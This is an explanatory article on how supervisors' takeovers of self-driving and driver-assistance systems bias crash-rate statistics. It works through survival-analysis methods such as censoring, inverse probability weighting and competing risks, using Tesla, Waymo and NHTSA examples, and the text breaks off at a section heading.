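# How human takeovers censor the evidence of AI failure in deployment statistics

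## How failures of supervised AI systems are counted

In supervised deployment, an AI system does real work while a person watches it and can take control. For example, a driver sits behind the wheel of a car that steers itself, or a programmer reads the commands that a software agent proposes and blocks the bad ones. The person is there because the system makes mistakes and a human can catch some of them. Supervision also makes the mistakes hard to count, because most safety statistics count harm, and a person who steps in early enough prevents it.

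A takeover occurs when the overseer takes control from the system, or stops or replaces what it is doing. Driving automation has the best takeover records, partly because the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road-safety regulator, makes companies report crashes. At Level 2 on the Society of Automotive Engineers (SAE) scale, according to NHTSA's *Levels of Automation*, the system steers and controls speed while the driver watches the road and stays fully responsible. At Level 4 the system does all the driving within a limited service area and needs no human driver.

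Humans supervise both Level 2 and Level 4 systems. Tesla sells a driver-assistance feature called Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD. In *Article 39*, a dossier for European regulators, the company classes FSD as Level 2 and expects the driver to be ready to intervene at all times. Level 4 cars need no driver once they are finished, but companies test them with one. *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data* (Schwall, Daniel and colleagues, 2020) describes the trained operators who sit in the driver's seat of Waymo's robotaxis, let the software steer and take over when a collision looks possible. The paper covers more than 6.1 million miles in the Phoenix area, of which the cars drove only 65,000 with nobody behind the wheel.

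### Rates, hazards and censored drives

The usual measure of safety is the failure rate, which is the number of failures divided by engaged exposure (the miles, hours or tasks during which the system was in control). For example, 20 crashes in 10 million engaged miles is a rate of 2 crashes per million engaged miles.

Outsiders often lack the data to calculate failure rates. NHTSA's *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting* requires companies to report certain crashes if the automation was in use within 30 seconds of the crash. It does not require them to report how many vehicles they run or how far those vehicles drive, so nobody can turn the federal counts into rates. The counts are also incomplete, because the maker of a privately owned Level 2 car may learn of a crash only if the owner reports it to the company.

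Tesla publishes the number of miles driven under FSD. In 2025, cars with its Hardware 4 computer covered about 1.9 billion of these miles in North America, 63% of them on highways. The highway share was 46% when people drove Teslas by hand with ordinary active safety features. In *New Tesla FSD safety data*, the safety engineer Phil Koopman argued that drivers tend to use FSD on the easier miles, which makes its safety record look better. A rate per engaged mile covers only the driving that people choose to hand over, which may be easier than driving in general.

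A rate is also an average, and danger comes in bursts. The hazard is the rate at which an event occurs at a given moment among cases in which it has not yet occurred. Clark, Bradburn and colleagues (2003), in *Survival Analysis Part I*, illustrated it with 825 ovarian cancer patients in Edinburgh. About a third died within a year of diagnosis. The hazard of death was high in that first year and lower afterwards, so a woman who had already lived three years faced less danger in the coming month than one who had just heard the diagnosis. In symbols, for a short interval Δ:

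h(t) ≈ P(event between t and t + Δ, given none before t) ÷ Δ

Dividing failures by exposure gives a good estimate of the hazard if the hazard is constant. On the road, however, the hazard jumps when a truck cuts in and falls back a few seconds later. Dividing failures by 10 million miles averages those seconds with long stretches of empty highway.

An observation is censored when it ends before the event of interest occurs. If a cancer patient in remission moves abroad after two years and the clinic loses touch, the doctors know only that any relapse came later than that. A takeover censors a drive in much the same way. If the supervisor takes the wheel at mile 40, the software drove 40 miles without a crash, but nobody can observe what it would have done next.

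The standard treatment keeps those 40 miles in the denominator and adds nothing to the numerator. Clark and colleagues point out that this is valid only if the cases that drop out are as likely to have the event later as the cases that stay. Barenbrug, Godding and colleagues (2026) describe an exception in *A survival guide for drug survival studies in dermatology*. Patients whose skin drug is not working may change hospitals and so drop out of the data, even though they are more likely than most to stop taking the drug. Statisticians call this informative censoring, and supervisors cause it by doing their job, which includes taking the wheel when a crash looks imminent.

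### What a takeover does to a failure

A takeover can prevent a failure from causing a crash, in which case no event enters the record. Former Tesla employees who labelled video for training FSD told Reuters (2026) that drivers had grabbed control at the last second when the software failed to recognise pedestrians in crosswalks. Reuters relied on the employees' descriptions and did not see the clips, so the frequency of such cases is unknown. Without a collision, the company has no crash to report, and the miles up to the takeover go into the denominator as safe miles. Senators Edward Markey and Richard Blumenthal complained of this gap in a letter to NHTSA and asked the agency to collect reports of dangerous incidents that stop short of a crash (Office of Senator Ed Markey, 2026).

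When a supervisor takes over too late to prevent a crash, a human is driving at the moment of impact, and the failure can be counted as the human's. *Automated Vehicle Crash Sequences* (2021) examines disengagements in the records of automated-vehicle crashes. A disengagement is a logged moment when automated driving stops, whoever caused it. In 68% of cases, the collision immediately followed the disengagement, with no other manoeuvre in between. Crash records contain only the takeovers that failed, so this percentage does not show how often takeovers succeed.

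The system can also disengage on its own. NHTSA's *Autopilot & First Responder Scenes* (2022) covers 16 crashes in which Teslas using Autopilot, the company's older driver-assistance system, hit emergency or road-maintenance vehicles. On average, Autopilot gave up control less than one second before impact. In the 11 crashes for which NHTSA had detailed data, no driver took evasive action between five and two seconds before the collision. A count restricted to crashes with the system engaged at impact could miss such cases, and they would be attributed to the driver even though the software was controlling the car until just before impact. An attribution window, a period after a takeover during which a crash still counts against the system, reduces the problem. Tesla's window lasts five seconds, according to Reuters, and NHTSA's lasts 30.

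Some takeovers cause harm that would not otherwise have happened. A Waymo test driver in Mountain View, California, saw a car move abruptly towards his lane, took control and moved quickly to the right. He had not seen a motorcyclist who had just pulled into the right lane to pass, and the collision injured the rider. According to Waymo's *The very human challenge of safe driving* (2018), simulation showed that the software would have avoided the collision by slowing and shifting slightly within its lane. Waymo had an obvious interest in that result, but a takeover could plausibly cause such a crash, because a test driver has to act on a glance with part of the scene out of view.

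Electrek's *Tesla remote operator crashed a ‘Robotaxi’ in Houston, NHTSA data shows* (2026) describes three crashes reported by Tesla in which a remote operator took over a robotaxi that had stopped or got stuck. The operators drove into a metal fence at 8 mph in July 2025, a construction barricade at 9 mph in January 2026 and a hidden tree stump at 2 mph in May 2026. Without the takeovers, the cars would presumably have stayed where they were and not crashed. Electrek adds that every remote intervention to appear in a crash report ended in a collision, but interventions that end safely don't produce crash reports. Tesla does not disclose how many remote takeovers ended well.

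Companies also differ in what they let remote staff do. Waymo told Senator Markey in February 2026 that its remote staff give the car guidance, which the software can reject, but do not drive it. Such guidance is not a takeover, so counts of remote takeovers at the two companies would not be comparable.

Crash counts can also overstate software failures. Platform Aeronaut's *NHTSA SGO crash report* reproduces the federal record of the January barricade crash. The record's engagement field reads "Verified Engaged", but according to the narrative in the same record, the remote operator was in control. Anyone who sorted crashes by that field alone would attribute a human's mistake to the software.

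### One fleet, five crash rates

A hypothetical fleet drives 10 million miles with the system engaged and meets 100 situations that would end in a crash if nobody intervened. In 10 of them, the system crashes while engaged. In the other 90, a supervisor takes over and prevents 80 crashes but fails to prevent 10. Of the 10 crashes after a takeover, 6 happen within five seconds, 3 between five and 30 seconds, and 1 later. Supervisors also take over 900 times when there is no danger, and no crash follows.

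| What counts as a failure | Crashes | Crashes per million engaged miles |
|---|---|---|
| Crashes with the system engaged at impact | 10 | 1 |
| Those, plus crashes within 5 seconds of a takeover | 16 | 1.6 |
| Those, plus crashes 5 to 30 seconds after a takeover | 19 | 1.9 |
| Those, plus any later crash that the takeover failed to avoid | 20 | 2 |
| All crashes that would have happened without takeovers | 100 | 10 |

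A press office could accurately publish any of the five rates with a footnote defining it. The highest rate is ten times the lowest, although all five describe the same cars, roads and supervisors.

In the table's example, the human and the machine together have 2 crashes per million miles. This rate counts all 20 crashes, because it makes no difference to the people inside who was steering. The unsupervised failure rate, which measures how safe the machine would be alone, is 10 crashes per million miles.

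If u is the unsupervised failure rate and p is the share of dangerous situations in which the supervisor avoids the crash, the joint rate is u × (1 − p). In this fleet, that is 10 × (1 − 0.8) = 2. A fleet with much better software but less attentive supervisors, with u = 4 and p = 0.5, would also have a joint rate of 2, so the joint rate alone doesn't show whether a low rate comes from good software or good supervision. The formula assumes that no takeover causes a crash, which is true of the invented fleet. A swerve like the one in Mountain View would raise the joint rate without changing u.

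The figure of 1 per million doesn't answer either question, because it depends as much on how soon supervisors take over as on what the software does. If they had also taken over in the remaining 10 situations, half a second before impact and too late to change the outcome, the count of crashes with the system engaged would fall from 10 to zero, but there would still be 20 crashes. The rates of 1.6 and 1.9 are better, but only as approximations to 2. No attribution window, however long, can raise the rate to 10, because the other 80 crashes never happened.

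Counting takeovers instead of crashes does not solve the problem. The invented fleet has 990 takeovers, or 99 per million miles, but only 90 of them happened in dangerous situations. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020) rejects the disengagement rate as a safety indicator for similar reasons. The rate depends on the supervisor's ability to react quickly and correctly, and imperfect supervision leads to both unnecessary and missed takeovers. That ability also changes as the software develops, so a falling rate may mean that the software has improved or that supervisors have stopped paying attention.

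In a real fleet, u has to be estimated. Waymo's engineers tried to estimate it for the Phoenix miles with counterfactual simulation, which reconstructs on a computer what would have happened without the takeover. Schwall and colleagues counted 20 actual contacts between a Waymo car and another object or person, most of them minor. Two of the 20 came after a takeover, and in simulation both would have been somewhat worse without it. The simulations also showed 27 contacts that takeovers had prevented. The count for the same miles is therefore 18 if it includes only contacts without a prior takeover, 20 if it includes all contacts that happened, and 47 if it includes all those expected of the software alone.

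The increase from 20 to 47 is a little over twofold, compared with fivefold in the invented fleet, and it depends on simulations that the engineers themselves call "informative, but not definitive". They also found no simulated contact in more than 99.9% of disengagements, so takeovers that prevent a contact are a much smaller share of real takeovers than of those in the invented fleet.

Public claims often attribute a joint rate to the machine alone. Tesla's chief financial officer said in July 2025 that a car on FSD was ten times safer. Ten of the traffic-safety researchers Reuters consulted objected that FSD is not truly autonomous, so Tesla's statistics compare an average human driver with an average human driver using FSD. Tesla partly concedes this in its European dossier, which lists the driver's ability to take over among the reasons for FSD's low collision rates.

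The joint crash rate of driver and system is the relevant measure for a Level 2 car with an attentive driver, but not for a car with no driver. According to NHTSA's *Tesla Cybercab FMVSS Certification* (2026), Tesla began commercial service in Austin on September 3, 2026, with a small number of Cybercabs, which have no permanently attached steering wheel or pedals. A passenger who sees the car fail to react to a pedestrian cannot grab the wheel, so a crash rate recorded with Tesla's customers ready to take over does not apply to that ride.

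## Takeovers as informative censoring

To estimate the unsupervised failure rate from supervised driving, an analyst has to infer what would have happened after each takeover. Survival analysis, the statistics of time until an event, has a standard method for this, but it works only under an assumption about why observation stopped.

### The independent censoring assumption

Statisticians call the assumption independent censoring. Among cases with the same measured conditions, those censored at time t must have the same later hazard as those still under observation. In symbols, for a supervised car and any later time u:

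h(u | takeover at t, L) = h(u | still engaged at t, L)

Here h is the hazard of a failure with the software left in control, and L is everything the log recorded up to time t, such as speed, weather and the distance to the car ahead. The left-hand side describes driving by the software that never took place, because a human had taken over by then. Nobody can confirm the equation from the log alone. According to *Position* (2025), a paper on evaluating survival models, this is generally true of censored data.

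Whether the assumption is plausible depends on what the log contains. Suppose that both crashes and supervisor takeovers are more common in rain. Interrupted drives are then more dangerous than average, and a calculation that ignores the weather will give the wrong answer. But if supervisors in the rain take over at arbitrary moments, an interrupted wet drive is no more dangerous than a wet drive that continues, and analysing wet and dry driving separately gives the right answer. *Overcoming Dependent Censoring in the Evaluation of Survival Models* (2025) uses the term dependent censoring for cases where censoring and the event being studied remain linked even after such an adjustment. If the log doesn't record cyclists, a supervisor who takes over in the rain because the car is drifting towards one creates such a link.

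The most common method for censored data is the Kaplan–Meier estimator, which multiplies the shares of cases that get past each event. Suppose ten cars set out with the software engaged. One crashes at mile 10, supervisors take over five others at mile 20, and one of the remaining four crashes at mile 30. Nine of ten cars got past mile 10 and three of four got past mile 30, so the estimated probability of driving beyond mile 30 without a crash is 0.9 × 0.75 = 0.675.

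The five interrupted cars count in the first fraction but not in the second. In effect, the calculation gives them the same one-in-four chance of crashing at mile 30 as the four cars that carried on. That is reasonable if the supervisors took over to stop for lunch. If they took over because all five cars were heading for a barrier, only three of the ten would have got past mile 30 without the takeovers, and the estimate is more than double the true figure of 0.3. In *Nonparametric Estimation from Incomplete Observations* (1958), Kaplan and Meier warned that the assumption "deserves careful scrutiny" in practice.

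Anyone who treats a plain rate of crashes per engaged mile as the unsupervised failure rate makes the same assumption, that the interrupted drives would have gone on to crash at that rate too.

Overgaard and Hansen (2019) proved in *On the assumption of independent right censoring* that the Kaplan–Meier estimator converges to the true survival curve if and only if the hazard among cases still under observation equals the hazard that would apply without censoring. This condition is slightly weaker than the equation above, because differences between interrupted and continuing drives could in principle cancel out. A supervisor who takes over when a crash looks imminent violates both conditions, because the drives that continue are the ones that looked safe.

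A takeover also changes the drive itself, whereas a failed modem only interrupts the record. For censoring events that change what follows, Wen, Sarvet and Young (2025), in *On treating right-censoring events like treatments*, ask whether the research question assumes a world without the event. The unsupervised failure rate describes a world without takeovers, and the joint rate of driver and system describes one in which they continue. In their simulations where the censoring event itself lowered survival, the gap between the two kinds of quantity grew as censoring became more common. The standard adjustment for measured conditions recovered the quantity for the world without censoring events.

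### How attentive supervisors make software look safer

In the hypothetical fleet, supervisors took over in 90 of the 100 dangerous situations and on 900 harmless occasions. The engaged crash rate was 1 per million miles, while the unsupervised failure rate was 10 per million miles.

If censoring were independent, each of the 990 interrupted drives would have continued with a hazard of 1 crash per million miles, and together they would have produced about 0.001 crashes over the next mile. In fact, 90 of them would have crashed almost at once. Each takeover in a dangerous situation removes a crash from the numerator of the crash rate but only a few seconds of driving from the denominator.

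If q is the share of dangerous situations in which the supervisor takes over before the crash, whether or not the takeover succeeds, the size of the bias is easy to calculate:

engaged crash rate = u × (1 − q)

In the fleet, u = 10 and q = 0.9, so the engaged rate is 1. With q = 0.5 it would be 5, and with q = 0.99 it would be 0.1. The same software would appear fifty times safer with the most alert supervisors than with the least alert ones. (The share p in the earlier formula for the joint rate was 0.8, because 10 of the 90 takeovers failed to prevent a crash.)

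Real figures for q are scarce. Schwall and colleagues ran simulations for Waymo's Phoenix miles and estimated that the software alone would have had 47 contacts. Operators took over before 29 of them, so q is about 0.62 and the engaged contact rate was 38% of the unsupervised rate.

Transplant medicine has a similar problem. A patient who receives a liver transplant leaves the waiting list, so nobody learns how long that patient would have lived without it. *Revising model for end-stage liver disease from calendar-time cross-sections* explains that this breaks the independent censoring assumption, because the blood-test results that predict death on the list also affect who gets a transplant. If the sickest patients tend to get transplants first, an analyst who ignored this link would underestimate how deadly the wait is.

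The bias would disappear if takeovers were unrelated to danger. Suppose the fleet's supervisors took over on a fixed schedule and drove half of the miles themselves. The software would drive the other 5 million miles and, if danger is evenly spread, encounter 50 of the 100 dangerous situations. It would crash in all 50, so the measured rate would be 10 crashes per million miles, which is the true rate.

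The bias would reverse if people took over where the software was least likely to crash. Suppose half of the 10 million miles are easy and contain only 20 of the 100 dangerous situations. If test drivers drove the easy half themselves, to save the software for harder roads, the software would crash 80 times in the other 5 million miles. The engaged rate would be 16 per million, which overstates the rate for the whole network.

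Takeovers for planned turns may or may not distort the rate. When a driver takes over to follow a route off a motorway, the takeover does not distort the rate if the software handles exits as well as it handles other roads, but it hides a failure if the software cannot take the exit safely.

### Do drivers take over in response to danger?

*Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving* (Wang and Zhou, 2026) provides the main direct test on real roads. Its dataset, ADAS-TO, contains 16,446 takeover clips from 364 drivers using Level 2 systems in 99 car models. Each 20-second clip is centered on the logged disengagement and combines road video with data on speed, steering, pedals and the vehicle ahead. The recording equipment ran software based on openpilot, a driver-assistance program that either controlled the car itself or recorded while the manufacturer's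 system did. The researchers made some of the recordings around Tampa, Florida, and volunteers contributed the rest.

Most of the takeovers were planned. Wang and Zhou labelled 4,192 clips as turns, 2,581 as lane changes and 3,090 as stops for traffic lights, stop signs or similar reasons. Together, these make up 60% of the dataset. Another 6,329 takeovers happened while the car was keeping its lane or following another vehicle, and 254 fitted no category.

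Treating the planned 60% as harmless censoring would be a mistake. Wang and Zhou describe stops at red lights and stop signs as beyond the systems' capabilities, so without a takeover many of these cars would presumably have driven into the junction. Routine takeovers at traffic lights could therefore matter more than last-second rescues when estimating how often a Level 2 system would fail with nobody watching.

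Wang and Zhou excluded the planned manoeuvres from their analysis of danger and studied episodes in which the car was closing on the vehicle ahead. They measured urgency by looming, which is the closing speed divided by the gap. A car 30 metres behind another and gaining on it at 3 metres per second has a looming of 0.1 per second. If neither car changed speed, they would collide in 10 seconds.

To find out how people handle such approaches, they fitted a car-following model to 822 cases in which a driver had just taken over and kept following the same vehicle:

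braking = 3.21 × v^0.74 × s^(−0.22) × looming

Here v is the car's speed in metres per second and s is the gap in metres. The response follows after about a third of a second. At 25 metres per second (90 km/h), the car in the example would brake at about 1.6 metres per second squared.

They then applied the model to the assisted driving before each takeover. Starting from the car's real speed and position, they simulated one second of human driving behind the vehicle ahead, which moved as it had in the recording. Excess looming is the real looming minus the simulated looming. At a gap of 30 metres, an excess of 0.01 per second means the assisted car was closing about 0.3 metres per second faster than the simulated human.

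The main analysis covers 308 disengagements and 1,887 closing episodes, each followed for up to three seconds. Each additional 0.01 per second of excess looming raised the odds of a disengagement in the next quarter-second by about 20% (95% confidence interval roughly 10% to 31%). The estimate adjusts for the car's speed, the closing speed, looming itself and how fast looming was changing. The increase was the same when Wang and Zhou dated the takeover from the first pedal press, and about 12% when they compared episodes from the same drive.

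The drivers were more likely to take over when the system was handling an approach less cautiously than a person would, as one would expect if takeovers are informative censoring, with more of them when there is more danger. But excess looming is only a sign of danger. The recordings do not show what would have happened if the system had stayed on, as Wang and Zhou acknowledge, and a car that brakes late may still stop in time.

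The drivers in the sample volunteered recordings of their own driving, so they may supervise more carefully than the average owner, and some contributed far more clips than others. Wang and Zhou also selected the episodes with and without takeovers by different rules, so the data can't be used to estimate how often drivers take over per hour of ordinary driving.

Excess looming also improved prediction only slightly, raising the AUROC from 0.756 to 0.765. The AUROC is the probability that a model gives a higher score to a randomly chosen interval that ended in disengagement than to a randomly chosen one that did not. Random guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect model scores 1. Ordinary measurements of speed and distance therefore already contained most of the usable signal, which is encouraging for efforts to correct the bias with logged data.

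Wang and Zhou faced a censoring problem when they used the Kaplan–Meier estimator to measure how long drivers needed to resolve an approach after taking over. Of 2,031 cases, 772 ended early because the recording lost track of the vehicle ahead, and 34 because the driver switched the assistance back on. They warn that lost tracking may depend on how serious the conflict was and that their confidence intervals do not account for this. The warning concerns recovery times, but it applies more strongly to failure rates censored by takeovers, because a supervisor is there to react to danger, whereas a sensor loses a vehicle for many reasons.

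### Weighting the drives that supervisors left alone

If the log records the conditions that lead supervisors to take over, an analyst can correct the bias with inverse probability of censoring weighting. Robins and Finkelstein (2000), in *Correcting for Noncompliance and Dependent Censoring in an AIDS Clinical Trial*, applied the method to patients who departed from their assigned treatment or left the study. The idea is to let the cases that remain under observation stand in for similar cases that do not. Xuan, Mt-Isa and colleagues (2025), in *Using inverse probability of censoring weighting to estimate hypothetical estimands*, set out the procedure for clinical trials, and it carries over to driving as follows:

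1. End each drive at its takeover and discard whatever came afterwards.
2. Divide the engaged driving into short intervals. Fit a model, usually a logistic regression, that gives the probability π of a takeover in each interval from the conditions logged up to that point.
3. For each drive that is still engaged after k intervals, calculate its weight: W = 1 ÷ [(1 − π₁) × (1 − π₂) × … × (1 − πₖ)]. The product in brackets is the probability that a drive in those conditions would have lasted so long without a takeover.
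4. Multiply every crash and every mile by its weight, and calculate the failure rate from the weighted totals.

Xuan and colleagues illustrate the weights with a trial in which half of the remaining control patients experience an interrupting event, such as a change of treatment, after the first month. The other half have 60 outcome events in 240 person-months. Each of these patients had a 0.5 probability of staying uninterrupted, so each receives a weight of 2. The weighted totals are 120 events in 480 person-months, which is what the whole group would have had without interruptions.

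In the fleet, a drive in a dangerous situation had a 1 − 0.9 = 0.1 probability of staying engaged. Each of the 10 engaged crashes therefore gets a weight of 1 ÷ 0.1 = 10, representing itself and nine takeovers, which brings the weighted total to 100 crashes. The dangerous seconds also get a weight of 10, but they cover so few of the 10 million miles that the denominator hardly changes. Ordinary miles keep a weight close to 1, because needless takeovers happen only about once in 11,000 miles. The corrected rate is 10 crashes per million miles, equal to the unsupervised failure rate.

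Farahmand, Lopez-Mendez and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Decision Curve Analysis for Survival Risk Prediction Models*, tested the method on simulated patients whose true outcomes they knew. They estimated net benefit, a score that rises when a prediction model correctly selects patients for treatment and falls when it selects patients who don't need it. When the same patient characteristics drove both the outcome and the censoring, conventional estimates were up to 58% too low, while estimates using correctly specified weights were off by at most 4%.

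The correction can also change a decision. In real data on 686 women with breast cancer, Farahmand and colleagues found that, over a range of risk thresholds, the conventional analysis favoured using a prediction model to choose whom to treat, while the weighted analysis favoured treating everyone. The largest weight in that cohort was about 5. Each crash counted in the fleet must be given a weight of 10, so the fleet estimate depends far more heavily on a few observed cases.

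### Danger that the log does not measure

The weighted Kaplan–Meier estimator depends on a correct model of the censoring hazard, as Kawahara, Shinozaki and Matsuyama (2020) point out in *Doubly robust estimator of risk in the presence of censoring*. Here, that means modeling why people take over, and no statistical test can show that the model includes every relevant condition. When Farahmand and colleagues left out one of the two characteristics that drove censoring in their simulations, the weighted estimates were off by up to 23%, even though the omitted characteristic was correlated with the one they kept.

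Supervisors can see hazards that logs miss. Wang and Zhou reviewed 749 safety-critical takeovers by hand and found 323 in which the car was rapidly closing on a vehicle ahead. In 97 of these, the vehicle was plainly visible in the video, but the logged data omitted it, picked it up late or was inconsistent with the video. A driver who brakes for such a vehicle is reacting to danger, but a model fitted to the log may treat the road as clear. Even their full model of disengagement, set to give false alarms in about 5% of comparison episodes, flagged only 148 of the 308 disengagements.

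The correction can be badly wrong even if the log misses only a little of what the supervisor sees. Suppose the fleet's log doesn't distinguish the 100 situations that would end in a crash. It shows only that 1,320 situations had high looming, including those 100 and all 900 needless takeovers. Supervisors took over in 990 of the 1,320, or 75%, so each high-looming drive that stayed engaged gets a weight of 1 ÷ 0.25 = 4. The 10 engaged crashes then count as 40, and the corrected rate is 4 per million instead of the true 10.

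The correction fails because supervisors could partly tell which drives were heading for a crash. They took over in 90% of the flagged drives that would otherwise have crashed and in 74% of the others. As a result, 10 of the 330 flagged drives left alone crashed (3%), whereas 90 of the 990 interrupted drives would have crashed without a takeover (9%). The equation for independent censoring requires these two crash rates to be equal.

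An analyst also has to keep re-estimating the weights, because better software is likely to change how much supervisors trust the car, as *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* points out. Takeover probabilities fitted to last year's software could therefore give the wrong weights for this year's, even with the same roads and supervisors.

### Situations in which supervisors always act

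Weighting also requires positivity, which means that a drive must have some chance of continuing without a takeover under every combination of conditions. If supervisors always take over in a certain kind of situation, the probability of staying engaged is zero, the weight would be 1 ÷ 0, and there is no engaged drive to apply it to. Xuan and colleagues distinguish structural violations, where certain cases are bound to be interrupted, from violations that arise by chance in a small sample. More data can fix only the violations that arise by chance.

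Suppose that 20 of the fleet's 100 dangerous situations involve a pedestrian on a crossing and that supervisors take over in all 20. The other 80 situations contain 70 takeovers and the 10 engaged crashes, so the weight is 1 ÷ (1 − 70/80) = 8. The weighted total is 80 crashes, or 8 per million miles. This total includes no pedestrian crashes, even though it looks like a successful correction, because the software never had the opportunity to hit anyone. Good supervisors create this gap in the data deliberately, and they are most likely to do so where a failure would be worst.

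The estimate is also unreliable when takeovers are nearly certain. If supervisors acted in 99% of the 100 dangerous situations, the software would crash once on average while engaged, and each crash would have a weight of 100. More than a third of such fleets would have no engaged crashes by chance, so their estimate would be zero. Two engaged crashes would give an estimate of 200.

Analysts can limit extreme weights, but doing so can bias the estimate. Farahmand and colleagues set a minimum of 0.02 for the estimated probability of remaining under observation, which caps the weight at 50. In the fleet with 99% takeovers, this cap would cut the average estimate from 100 crashes to 50. Analysts can also stabilise the weights by replacing the 1 in the numerator with, for example, the average probability of remaining. Xuan and colleagues found that this usually makes estimates more precise but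 can add bias when the analyst wrongly assumes that an effect is constant over time. In their example, stabilised weights gave a control-group rate of 0.365 events per person-month instead of the correct 0.344. A single crash rate for a whole fleet involves a similar simplification, because the hazard on the road varies from second to second.

### Sensitivity to unmeasured danger

An analyst who suspects that supervisors see more than the log records can at least calculate how much that would affect the failure estimate. Scharfstein and Robins (2002), in *Estimation of the failure time distribution in the presence of informative censoring*, developed a method that adjusts for the measured conditions and then varies the assumed strength of any remaining link between failure and censoring.

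In a simple version for the fleet with 1,320 flagged situations, let r be the risk that a situation where supervisors took over would otherwise have ended in a crash, divided by the crash risk in the flagged situations they left alone. The risk in those left alone is 10/330, so the 990 interrupted drives would have had 990 × r × 10/330 = 30r crashes. Adding the 10 observed crashes and dividing by 10 million miles gives an unsupervised failure rate of 1 + 3r per million miles.

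| Assumed r | Crashes that would have followed the 990 takeovers | All crashes without takeovers | Crashes per million miles |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 10 | 1 |
| 1 | 30 | 40 | 4 |
| 2 | 60 | 70 | 7 |
| 3 | 90 | 100 | 10 |
| 5 | 150 | 160 | 16 |

Weighting alone amounts to setting r = 1. The plain engaged rate of 1 per million is correct only if r = 0, meaning none of the 990 takeovers came before a crash. The true value of r in this fleet is 3, but it can't be determined from the log.

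A tipping-point analysis instead finds how large r would have to be to change a conclusion. *Bounding causal effects with an unknown mixture of informative and non-informative missingness* recommends it for researchers who struggle to name a plausible value in advance. The paper deals with data that are missing partly for reasons related to the outcome and partly for other reasons, much as a takeover log includes both rescues and planned takeovers. If human drivers crashed 7 times per million miles on the same roads, the fleet's software would look safer than those drivers for any r below 2 and more dangerous for any r above 2.

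A tipping point is more reassuring when unmeasured conditions could not plausibly be linked to censoring strongly enough to reach it. *Targeted Data Fusion for Region-Specific Survival Effects* (2025) reports such a check for two trials of an antibody meant to prevent HIV infection. To erase the estimated effect, an unmeasured factor would have needed to be associated with both infection and staying in the trial by a ratio of about 1.5. The measured characteristics had hazard ratios for censoring between 0.957 and 1.055, so an unmeasured factor of that strength would have been unusual.

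The same reassurance doesn't apply to a supervised car, because the supervisor is there to step in when there is danger. An r of 3 or 5 is quite possible, and if supervisors always take over, even a known r would be useless because there is no observed risk to multiply. To narrow the range, an analyst needs evidence about individual takeovers, such as a simulation of what the car would have done next.

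## Takeover and failure as competing risks

Treating takeovers as censoring requires assumptions about danger that an analyst cannot confirm from the logs. The analyst can instead treat a takeover as a competing risk, which is a separate outcome that prevents the event of interest from occurring or being seen. For example, a patient who dies of pneumonia cannot later die of heart disease, and software cannot crash a car after a human has taken control of it. This approach needs fewer assumptions, but its results describe the software and its supervisors together.

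### Four ways for an engaged drive to end

A drive with the system engaged can end in a failure, a takeover because of danger, a takeover for some other reason, or a planned stop. Over 10 million miles, the hypothetical fleet had 10 crashes with the system engaged, 90 takeovers because of danger, and 900 needless takeovers. Another 10 crashes happened after a takeover, and these count here as takeovers because the takeover came first.

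Each kind of ending has a cause-specific hazard, which is the rate at which it occurs among drives that have not yet ended in any way. For an ending of type j and a short distance Δ:

h_j(t) = P(type j between t and t + Δ, given no ending of any type before t) ÷ Δ

The fleet has 1 crash, 9 takeovers for danger and 90 other takeovers per million engaged miles. If the hazards are constant, the engaged crash rate of 1 per million miles is the cause-specific hazard of a crash.

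The cumulative incidence is the probability that a drive has ended in a particular way by a given distance. *Estimation of cumulative incidence functions in competing risks studies* (2002) defines it as F_j(t) = P(T ≤ t, δ = j), where T is the time of the first event and δ is its type. It depends on all the hazards, because a car can crash under the software's control at mile 500 only if nobody took over before then. If S(s) is the probability that the system is still engaged at mile s:

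F_j(t) = ∫₀ᵗ S(s) × h_j(s) ds

Suppose each car in the fleet drives until it crashes or a supervisor takes over. The combined hazard is 100 per million miles, so the probability that a car crashes within 10,000 miles, before any takeover, is (1/100) × (1 − e⁻¹), or 0.63%. A Kaplan–Meier calculation, which treats takeovers as censoring, gives 1.0%. Without supervisors, 9.5% of the cars would crash within that distance. The 0.63% therefore describes the supervised fleet, but the 1.0% describes neither the fleet nor the software alone.

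*Exploratory investigation of disengagements and crashes in autonomous vehicles under mixed traffic*, by Khattak, Fontaine and Smith, applied a related approach to records from California. Its model had three outcomes: a disengagement with a crash, a disengagement without one, and a crash without a disengagement. Software failures and the actions of other road users made a disengagement without a crash more likely. The model leaves out uneventful drives, so it compares kinds of events and does not give a hazard per mile.

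### Estimating cumulative incidence from drive records

The Aalen–Johansen estimator, named after the statisticians Odd Aalen and Søren Johansen, calculates cumulative incidence from records in which some drives are censored. For crashes, it works as follows:

1. List in order the distances at which drives ended in a crash or takeover.
2. Just before each crash, estimate the share of all drives that had not yet ended.
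3. Multiply that share by the fraction of the cars still under observation that crashed at that point.
4. Add up the results.

In the earlier example of ten cars, one crashed at mile 10, five had takeovers at mile 20, and one of the remaining four crashed at mile 30. The first crash adds 1 × 1/10 = 0.1 to the cumulative incidence of crashes, and the second adds 0.4 × 1/4 = 0.1. The cumulative incidence is therefore 20% for crashes and 50% for takeovers, and the other 30% of the cars are still driving. Separate Kaplan–Meier calculations would give 32.5% for crashes and 55.6% for takeovers, which add up to 118% when the 30% still driving are included.

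If a modem fails at mile 15, the car leaves the group under observation. The estimator assumes independent censoring only for such losses.

Analysts often want to know how a condition such as rain changes the cumulative incidence. The Fine–Gray model, named after Jason Fine and Robert Gray, answers this with a different quantity, the subdistribution hazard:

g_j(t) = P(type j between t and t + Δ, given no ending of type j before t) ÷ Δ

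The subdistribution hazard differs from the cause-specific hazard in which cars count as at risk. A car whose driver took over at mile 20 stays in the denominator at mile 30, although the software can no longer crash it. In return, the model links directly to cumulative incidence, since 1 − F_j(t) = exp(−∫₀ᵗ g_j(s) ds). If a condition raises the subdistribution hazard of a crash throughout, it also raises the share of drives that end in one. This makes the model useful for predicting how many engaged crashes a supervised fleet will have.

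Cumulative incidence is a poor guide to what causes crashes. Suppose nervous supervisors make 180 needless takeovers per million miles instead of 90, and nothing else changes. The software still crashes once per million engaged miles, but the cumulative incidence of a crash within 10,000 miles falls from 0.63% to 0.45%, because the cars travel fewer miles with the software engaged. A Fine–Gray model would associate nervous supervisors with fewer crashes. That is correct as a prediction, but a reader could easily conclude, wrongly, that the software drives better when a nervous person is watching.

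### The same crash count from different software

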